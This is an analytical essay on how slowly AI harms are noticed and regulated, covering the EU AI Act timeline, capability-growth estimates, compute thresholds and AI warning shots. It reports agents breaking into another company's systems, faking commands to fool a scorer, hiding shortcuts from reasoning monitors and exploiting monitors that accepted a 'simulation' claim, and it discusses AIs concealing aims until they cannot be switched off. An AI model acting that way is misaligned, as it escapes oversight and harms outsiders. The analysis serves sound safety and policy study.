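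In the 52 stronger studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. So a school that measures only how many pupils use AI will not find out whether they are learning less. It needs to know what they use it for, but pupils who have a chatbot write their essays have good reason not to say so.

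### Evidence that ages before it appears

Careful studies take time, and AI models change while researchers are working. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually strong test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology, which matters because people fear it could help someone make a biological weapon. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks.

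The trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results were published in February 2026. Six months is fast for a randomised trial, but AI capabilities double roughly every four months, according to a figure cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, capabilities doubled one and a half times between the end of the trial and its publication, and four times by December 2026. Nobody can convert those doublings into a success rate for laboratory work. The newest models may also make little difference, but this trial can't establish that.

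The trial's result was also less reassuring than "no significant difference" may sound. Only roughly nine people completed the whole set, about 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of those without it. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but that may have been chance.

Old evidence can also make an AI system seem more harmful than it is. If a study reports a serious fault in a chatbot after the developer has fixed it, a school might ban the current version over a problem that no longer exists.

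### Why noticing takes so long

The simplest cause of delay is that nobody was looking. Anthropic had the records of the April incident all along. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run in other companies' test environments. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but it usually ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records.

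Sampling works well for common problems and badly for rare ones. If a company reviews a share s of its records, and an incident appears in n of them, the chance of examining at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^n

Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, with four in one incident and one in each of the other two. If the company had reviewed a random tenth of the runs (a hypothetical figure), it would have had a 34 percent chance of examining at least one run from the four-run incident and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Reviewers might also examine a run without recognising the problem.

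Developers are also slower to notice harm that falls on outsiders. OpenAI's three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, were all triggered by activity in its own systems, not by the attack on Hugging Face. The 19 July alert started the investigation that eventually led OpenAI to discover the attack, but the activity that triggered it played no part in the break-in. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

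Victims can't always be relied on to notice harm and report it. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, but it is a technology company with security staff. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything. In Philadelphia, the spam filter kept the false tip from detectives, so nobody asked where it had come from. By contrast, ChatGPT users noticed the flattering GPT-4o update at once, because they could see the fault and had an easy way to complain.

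Somebody who notices a harm may still not know what caused it. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that it was under attack, and OpenAI read about the attack and asked whether its own data were safe. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. They could compare credentials and logs, and investigators can usually identify a culprit from such evidence eventually. Economists studying youth employment have no comparable evidence, because no record shows that a company would have hired someone if AI had not existed.

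Tests before release are meant to catch problems early, but they often differ too much from real use. Anthropic's auditing gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the company later found. The misbehaviour arose in a kind of situation the company had never tested: a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being a simulation and had no solution within the permitted scope. Tests can mislead even when developers design them to measure the right thing. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research point out that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. They add that standard evaluations have recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

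Tests can also exaggerate danger. After the break-in, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses could make its models' attempts to compromise computer systems more than 100 times rarer in the same evaluation. A company that treated every alarming test result as a forecast of ordinary use would raise many false alarms, which is one reason staff learn to discount such results.

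Outsiders never see some of the most capable models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release and that only a small number of its staff used, so no customers could complain about it and no independent researchers could test it. Pistillo and colleagues argue that outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose about such models, and that companies disclose sporadically and use different measures. Regular reporting helps but adds its own delay. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so an incident just after one report might not be disclosed for six months unless the company reports it separately, as it did with the police tip.

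Finally, there may be far more alerts than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues, drawing on Anthropic's figures, report that the company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time staff. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged records first, so the 50 are not a random selection. Whether a person sees a serious case therefore depends mainly on how well those systems filter.

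Monitors and human reviewers can both misjudge evidence of a problem. Anthropic tested some newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, on the records of its first three incidents. They caught two but missed the one that worried the company most, because the model had concluded that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted that conclusion. During training, Anthropic's human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed exercises as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use too long. More alerts would not have helped in these cases, and could have made things worse by giving the reviewers less time for each one.

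### The incidents that nobody has found

The average of the delays in the table isn't a reliable estimate of the typical perception delay for AI, because the table contains only incidents that somebody found. An incident that stays hidden for three years can't appear in it until three years have passed.

The bias can be large. Suppose two incidents happen on the first day of every month for a year, and one always takes a month to notice while the other takes a year. The true average delay is six and a half months. By the next New Year's Day, people know about all 12 of the quickly noticed incidents but only one of the others, from the previous January. The average delay among these 13 is about 1.8 months, so an analyst with only those cases would conclude that companies notice problems more than three times as fast as they really do. Incidents that nobody ever notices would make the true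 average even longer, and they would stay missing from the data however long the analyst waited.

Anthropic's search of 481 million records reduces this uncertainty for one company and one kind of incident. It looked for signs that a model had reached the internet, so it provides little evidence about models that give harmful medical advice or do poor work that goes unnoticed. The Next Web mentions a claim by researchers that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. If the claim is right, the published timeline of that incident is incomplete.

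A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results will also look worse than one that never checks. All five rows of the table come from two developers, and all involve systems in training, tests or evaluations rather than systems serving customers. They show that a well-funded company with complete records of what its models did can overlook a serious incident for more than half a year. Thousands of other businesses run AI systems, many without such records. Harms from those systems could easily take longer to notice, but nobody has the data to say how much longer.

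## How long does it take to make and enforce rules for AI?

After officials recognise a harm, they have to agree on a rule and get companies to follow it. For the main duties in the European Union's AI Act, these two steps will take more than six and a half years. In the United States, the government took two of the most capable AI models off the market in June 2026 without passing a law.

### The AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

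The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each settled on a position and then negotiated a common text. *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) gives the dates of the steps up to the political agreement. Cooley, a law firm, gives the deadlines under the Act as the EU amended it in 2026.

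| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement |
| June 2024 | EU adopts the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
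| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products apply |

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. A system is high-risk if people use it in areas such as hiring, education, credit or policing, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device.

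The response delay ends with the adoption of the Act in June 2024, and the delivery delay starts there. Counted in calendar months from the proposal, the delays are:

| Part of the Act | Response delay | Delivery delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 38 | 8 | 46 |
| General-purpose models, duties apply | 38 | 14 | 52 |
| General-purpose models, Commission can enforce | 38 | 26 | 64 |
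| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 38 | 42 | 80 |
| High-risk systems inside products | 38 | 50 | 88 |

For high-risk systems, the wait after adoption is longer than the negotiations before it, so faster lawmaking alone would remove less than half of the total time.

These figures depend on the starting date. The proposal followed up on a 2020 White Paper (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). If the Commission had recognised the problem by the time it published that paper in February, the response delay was 52 months. But the Commission was partly trying to prevent harms it expected, so it would be unfair to count all of this time as lateness.

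Counting only the time until a rule applies also understates the delay, because a duty can apply without changing what companies do. Developers of general-purpose models had duties for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring them. Four months after the power to fine took effect, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

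Even people who followed the EU AI Act closely expected its first bans to start sooner than they did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), which covers the steps up to Parliament's vote in March 2024, lists December 2024 as the start date, but the bans started in February 2025.

### ChatGPT arrives during the negotiations

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. This works for a program that ranks job applications, but it works badly for ChatGPT, whose developer does not choose whether people use it to rank job applications, write a school essay or explain a medical test.

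OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. EU governments settled their position on the AI Act six days later, according to the Council of the EU's timeline. Their text had some provisions for general-purpose systems but left the details to a later measure. In June 2023, Parliament added specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding duties, which put the whole agreement in doubt.

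The final Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

If legislators recognised the problem when ChatGPT was released, the response delay for these rules was 19 months, half the 38 months for the rest of the Act. The slow negotiations helped, because legislators could add the rules to a draft that was still open. A separate law that took 38 months from ChatGPT's release would have been adopted in January 2026. However, if the EU had finished the Act in 2022, it could have amended it to add the rules, and its later amendment of the Act shows that this need not take long.

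### Why the high-risk duties moved

The Act describes its high-risk duties in general terms, such as appropriate accuracy and human oversight. Companies can show compliance by following detailed technical standards, which European standards bodies write. These standards were late, and Cooley explains that without them companies faced legal uncertainty about how to prove compliance. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason for the postponement.

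The Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. A provisional agreement followed on 7 May 2026, then Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the duties for systems inside products by 12 months.

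The amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the Act itself. The amendment was much narrower, and everyone involved faced a fixed deadline. The late finish burdened companies, which for most of that time had to prepare for a date that would probably change but might not.

The same amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about five months after the Council's vote. A ban on a specific use can start quickly because companies need little technical guidance to follow it. Requiring a hiring system to be accurate enough takes longer because someone has to work out how accurate it must be and how to test it.

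Postponing the deadline by 16 months also leaves more products outside the rules, because the duties apply mainly to new systems. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2031 without meeting the duties. The delay matters less for software that companies redesign often, because a significant change ends the exemption.

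### Faster routes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect less than a year after it was introduced. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it 265 days later, on 29 September. The fastest of the three federal measures described earlier took 435 days to be enacted. The California act took effect on 1 January 2026, after a delivery delay of 94 days.

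The law could move quickly partly because it requires less than the EU's. Large developers have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and they may not punish staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. No one had to write a technical standard first. Wiener had also tried once before, with a stricter bill that he introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September. It took 23 months from the introduction of that bill for a law to take effect, nearly twice as long as from the introduction of the bill that passed.

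The US government moved faster still in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again 19 days later, on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

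Officials could act this fast because they already had the legal power, and because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers and could switch them off. Italy's data protection authority had a similar advantage when it acted against DeepSeek's chatbot within ten days of R1's release. As Liu notes, some rules can still apply where there is a gap in governance. An old law can cover part of a new problem while legislators work on the rest.

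This route has two drawbacks. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign rivals and adversaries, not to protect the public from unsafe products, so they suit some AI risks much better than others. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how long officials took to decide, or whether they decided well. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

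### How far AI moves while a rule is on its way

The growth rule from the lake example gives a rough idea of how much AI changes during these delays. A quantity with a doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(D/d) during a delay D. Over a 36-month delay, a quantity that doubles every 7 months doubles about 5.1 times and grows about 35-fold. One that doubles every 4 months doubles 9 times and grows 512-fold.

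The "time horizon" of AI models, as measured by the evaluator METR, has grown in roughly this way. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that the model can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works on it. In January, METR (2026) published three estimates of the doubling time, each for a different period. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

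| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 48 times |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 330 times |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | About 5,000 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | About 1,000 times |

At the latest rate, the time horizon would grow about tenfold in the year California took to make its law and bring it into force. It would grow about 3,300-fold in the 42 months between the adoption of the AI Act and the start of its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. Both figures assume that the rate was the same in 2024 and will still be the same in late 2027, which nobody can know.

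METR puts the time horizon of the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes, an increase of about 90 times in 32 months. Faisal reports that by November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Small errors in the doubling time greatly change the estimated growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over METR's tasks and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. This supports the trend, but a doubling time 10 percent longer than 3.6 months would still cut the growth over 36 months from about 1,000 times to about 550. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR changed its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

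These figures don't measure growth in harm or show that AI becomes 1,000 times more capable in general. The same proportional increase in task length can represent quite different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

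METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they need little background knowledge, and a computer can usually check the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that the AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

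METR's trend therefore deserves more weight for some harms than for others. It is probably a poor guide to how quickly AI changes work in a hospital or a school, where tasks are messy and success is hard to define. It is a better guide to hacking, because breaking into a computer system resembles the tasks METR uses and the attacker can see at once whether it worked. For harms like hacking, a legislator should assume that the AI systems in use when a rule takes effect will be far more capable than those in use when it was drafted.

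### When the number in the law goes out of date

A law on advanced AI has to specify which models it covers. Several governments have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and more training compute has usually produced a more capable model. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's law uses the same number. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

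A threshold based on training compute works less well if a model's ability comes from something other than training compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One of these is to let the model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps when it answers. This has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. The same model can then become much better at a hard problem with no change in its training compute.

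EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. Nine months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. The duties that depend on the threshold started in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, 32 months after the negotiators' agreement.

DeepSeek's R1 shows the gap. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

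6 × active parameters × training tokens

where active parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model uses for each step, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1. This gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The further training that turned V3 into R1 added comparatively little. Yet R1 came close to o1, then OpenAI's best reasoning model, in tests of mathematics and coding.

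The threshold can also become too low. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models pass a number that only the most advanced ones reached when legislators chose it. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by mid-2025. A regulator could end up studying many unremarkable models while a smaller, more capable one stays below the threshold.

Legislators foresaw some of this. Under the AI Act, computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data counts toward the threshold. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new law. California's law also counts fine-tuning and other later training, and the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027. These provisions shorten the delay by making the thresholds easier to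 correct, but some delay remains because somebody still has to notice that a threshold is out of date and decide to change it.

Neither law's threshold counts the computing power a model uses when it answers. Adding it would be awkward, since one customer may run a model for a second and another for a day. A threshold based on what models can do would avoid this problem, but it would depend on tests, and the incidents of 2026 showed that tests can give misleading results.

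Companies may also change their systems to avoid regulation. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* predicts that some will split up or relabel their systems to stay out of a regulated category. A developer who can choose between more training and more computing at the time of use has a reason to choose whichever the law doesn't cover.

### Does AI policy oscillate?

US policy has changed direction twice in less than three years. President Biden's order of October 2023 told developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked for early access to new models and forced Anthropic to withdraw two. The EU adopted strict duties and then postponed them. These swings look a little like those in the car dealer's stock, which went from too many cars to too few.

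In Forrester's sense, though, changes of direction count as oscillation only if each correction overshoots because its effects arrive late, and those late effects cause the next correction. If this explains AI policy, the effects of one policy should have been visible before governments reversed it.

| Change | What the earlier policy had done by then | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| US revokes the 2023 order, January 2025 | Officials had proposed a regular reporting rule but not finished it | A new president who had promised to revoke the order |
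| US acts on new models, June 2026 | Developers had worked for 17 months without the 2023 order | Much more capable models |
| EU postpones high-risk duties, June 2026 | Nothing, because the duties had not started | Late standards, industry pressure and a wider drive to cut rules |

The election almost completely explains the timing of the 2025 repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day in office. That timing makes it unlikely that the order's effects drove the repeal. Rivalry with China also played a part, since the order that replaced it three days later made American dominance in AI an explicit goal.

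The change in 2026 is a more plausible example of feedback, because the same president was in office and there had been no presidential election in between. But officials may have been responding to a new situation, which would not be oscillation. The withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models within three weeks could be a small overcorrection, or the government could have lifted the order because it got what it wanted. The administration has not released the information that would settle this.

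The EU postponed the duties before they began, so it cannot have been reacting to their effects. Lobbying and politics explain much of the postponement. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Cooley reports that member states also raised concerns. AI was also only one of many subjects the Commission targeted, since it has put forward ten packages to simplify EU law since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These explanations are compatible with the official one, because the standards were late and companies had an interest in saying so.

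The EU's amendment delays the high-risk duties but leaves them largely as they were, with exceptions such as AI in machinery, so the EU did not swing back past its starting point. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. In the oscillation equation, the amendment lengthens the delay T and leaves the strength of the correction k almost unchanged, which makes a loop less stable.

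The dates alone don't support the oscillation theory, because the two US moves towards tighter control are far too few to show a regular cycle. They came 32 months apart. In the simplest case of steady swings, one full swing lasts four times the delay, so this gap would imply a delay of eight months, but any two dates would imply some delay. Sterman could trace the swings in the beer game to the players because he set customer demand himself. Nobody can control elections, foreign rivals and AI progress to see whether policy would still swing.

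Elections, lobbying and rivalry therefore better explain the reversals so far, but delay may still have contributed. When a new government takes office or companies complain about the cost, few people defend a rule that has not yet produced visible benefits, and neither the 2023 order nor the EU's high-risk duties had done so.

A real oscillation could also begin later. The EU's duties for AI in hiring and credit do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the public may see harm from these uses continue, and legislators may overlook the duties already adopted and add more, as Sterman's players overlooked orders they had already placed and ordered more.

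## Will clear warning signs come in time, and would anyone act on them?

A shock can speed up rule-making that would otherwise take many years. Governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer only two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. Many people similarly expect that an AI warning shot will make the worst risks obvious and that governments will then act.

People who doubt this make at least three separate claims:

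- No clear sign will come before a catastrophe.
- Signs will come, but people will take them for minor faults.
- People will understand the signs, but too late to act on them.

Evidence against one of these claims may do nothing to the others. An AI system that misbehaves in public, for example, counts against the first claim but leaves open whether anyone will take it seriously. A warning helps only if all three claims are false, so moderate doubts about each can add up to a serious one. If there is a 70 percent chance that a clear sign comes, a 70 percent chance that people then read it correctly and a 70 percent chance that enough time remains, the chance of a timely response is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. (These figures are invented.)

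### Smoke under the door

The best-known argument about warnings is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI that is smarter than people. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent responded to the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Of eight groups of three ordinary students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

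Yudkowsky concludes that people in the groups were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that there will be no equivalent signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. There may be many signs that AGI is close, but people will always be able to argue about what those signs mean.

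Yudkowsky's example is Go, a board game that some people had said would be one of the last things computers mastered before AGI. When the program AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016, anyone could reply that Go was easier than expected, as people had said about chess. He didn't expect insiders to know better either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. In a passage highlighted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Yudkowsky warned that people who wait for certainty will at best act too late to help much.

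Despite its title, the essay mainly supports the second claim, that people will explain the signs away. Its historical cases are hand-picked. Yudkowsky accepts that many people who called flight decades away were right when they said it, so the cases show that experts' sense of whether a technology is near or far is a poor guide to when it will arrive. The essay is also about noticing that a *capability* is close, whereas a harm can be harder to explain away because it has victims and often leaves records.

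Yudkowsky expected that talk of imminent AGI would become respectable only very near the end, if at all. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), reports that warnings of existential risk have increasingly reached the broader public, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier". The fear of looking foolish has evidently weakened. This is reassuring if it happened earlier than Yudkowsky expected, but if he was right about the timing, the end he feared may be very near.

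One reader of the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, AI lacks a fire alarm partly because people haven't agreed on what to do when one goes off, and they could agree on that in advance.

The essayist Gwern goes further in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, arguing that people have to infer that an event was a warning shot, because by definition nothing terrible happened. One person may see a narrow escape where another sees a bug that is easy to patch. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, which threatened some users. It couldn't carry out the threats, Microsoft adjusted it, and people turned it into a running joke. Gwern compares this to industrial accidents, where investigators often find a long series of earlier faults that staff had grown used to because nothing bad followed.

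The signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in, which Axios covered in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), fit this description. But nobody writes a report on the many odd events that lead to nothing, and a company that stopped work for each one would get little done. Gwern's most useful point for policy is that a promise to act after a warning shot means very little unless people say beforehand what would count as one.

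### Would a dangerous system give itself away?

The claim that no clear warning sign will come depends mostly on the idea that an AI system could hide its aims. Suppose a system has aims its developers would reject and understands its own situation well. It would have a reason to behave while people can still switch it off, and to act on those aims only once they can't. Its visible failures would then not grow steadily from small to large.

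*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds another reason. The harm an AI does need not grow in proportion to its ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) will not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster that people survive will probably involve an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, and they may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

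There is now some evidence of concealment, though from systems with much humbler aims. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that when it accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning, the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them. Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in, found more deliberate concealment. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but they could also have fooled a person reading the same records.

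Those who expect gradual progress reply that systems will probably make failed attempts before they can succeed. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model that predicts it will be retrained gains little by waiting. Abilities are also uneven, and a system that is excellent at hacking may be poor at hiding what it did. The July agents fit this account well. In less than a week, they left more than 70,000 messages and files for one another on an unauthorised message board, which gave investigators a large record to examine.

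Many small failures would give people many chances to learn. If each one has a 10 percent chance of prompting a serious response, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. This assumes that people take the tenth failure as seriously as the first. If they get used to failures, and each one they ignore halves the chance that they respond to the next, the chance of a response after ten failures is only about 19 percent, and further failures barely raise it. Gradual progress is therefore a good reason to expect warning signs, but a much weaker reason to expect that people won't explain them away.

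### How much time would a warning leave?

The third claim, that people will understand too late, depends on how quickly systems improve after the first noticeable failure. Suppose that a system must be w times more capable to cause a catastrophe than to cause a failure that people notice, and that the relevant ability has a doubling time d. Then

time left = d × log₂(w)

If w is 16, the ability has to double four times. That takes four years if it doubles every year, but only sixteen months if it doubles every four months. If companies take three years in total to change what they do after the first failure, their response would come a year early in the slow case and twenty months late in the fast one.

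People lose some of this time if they misread the early signs. If they dismiss the first failure and take notice only two doublings later, half of the sixteen months is gone. This is why the second and third claims are hard to separate in practice, and why a very clear warning can be less useful than an unclear one that comes sooner.

Nobody knows the value of w, and it probably differs from one danger to another. The step from a noticeable failure to a very large one may be long for fraud, with plenty of visible harm in between, but it could be short for help with biological weapons. We can't determine from the formula whether there will be enough time, but it shows that relying on warnings means assuming something about the speed of progress as well as about politics.

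### What a successful warning would need

In 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to the most advanced AI development set out eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet to lead to effective action. They applied most of these conditions to several imagined disasters. The table lists the conditions and summarises their reasoning about one of those disasters, a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help.

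| Condition | Meaning | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a real chance of happening | Plausible |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent something worse | Doubtful |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough for people to share a moment of shock | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Yes |
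| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Probably not |
| Response ready | Advocates have a suitable policy prepared | Not assessed |

A pandemic is many people's first idea of a warning shot because it easily meets the three conditions about shock. The first serious problem is attributing it to AI. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and a virus designed with AI's help might carry no trace of that help. Investigators could find the culprit through the AI developer's records, but the company may have deleted them, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts or run a model privately.

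Even if people correctly attributed a pandemic to AI, there might not be a backlash. AI would help to develop vaccines and track the disease, so governments might well conclude that they needed more AI. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to deal with AI while companies kept developing it.

The response to COVID-19 gives this pessimism some support. The pandemic caused an estimated 15 to 35 million extra deaths. If Anyone Builds It notes that research on making viruses more dangerous continued largely unfettered around the world in 2025, although experts had not ruled out a laboratory leak as the cause. The United States had moved towards ending public funding for such work, but other countries had done little to coordinate with it. Warnings are most useful to people who already nearly know what they are doing. The same website contrasts the response to COVID-19 with the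 response to the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

The list of conditions is useful for spotting weak points, but it is too strict as a test. If a warning had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would meet all of them only 17 percent of the time. But the conditions tend to occur together, since a visceral event is often also sudden and unexpected. A response may not need all eight, since the ozone hole led to a treaty even though nobody could see or feel it.

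The backlash condition also depends on a view about how people should respond to a disaster. If a disaster led every company to adopt much better safeguards but didn't slow anything down, it would count as a failed warning. People who think only a halt will do would agree, but people who expect better safeguards to work would call the warning a success.

Campaigners for a pause in AI development put most weight on preparation, because they think people will recognise a warning only if they already know what it would mean and what to do next. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) apply the same idea to governments. They propose building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, before there is the political will to use it. A government that had to create these means after a disaster would lose much of the time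 that the warning had given it.

### Would a warning slow a race?

People could understand a warning perfectly and still carry on, if each developer thinks that stopping would only hand the lead to a rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives this worry a mathematical form. Two players are racing to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

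leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, I is the leader's cost of investment, and D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. The term (1 − π)D is the same in both lines because a catastrophe would hit both players. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out. Leading becomes the better choice once V exceeds

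I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D does not appear in this threshold at all.

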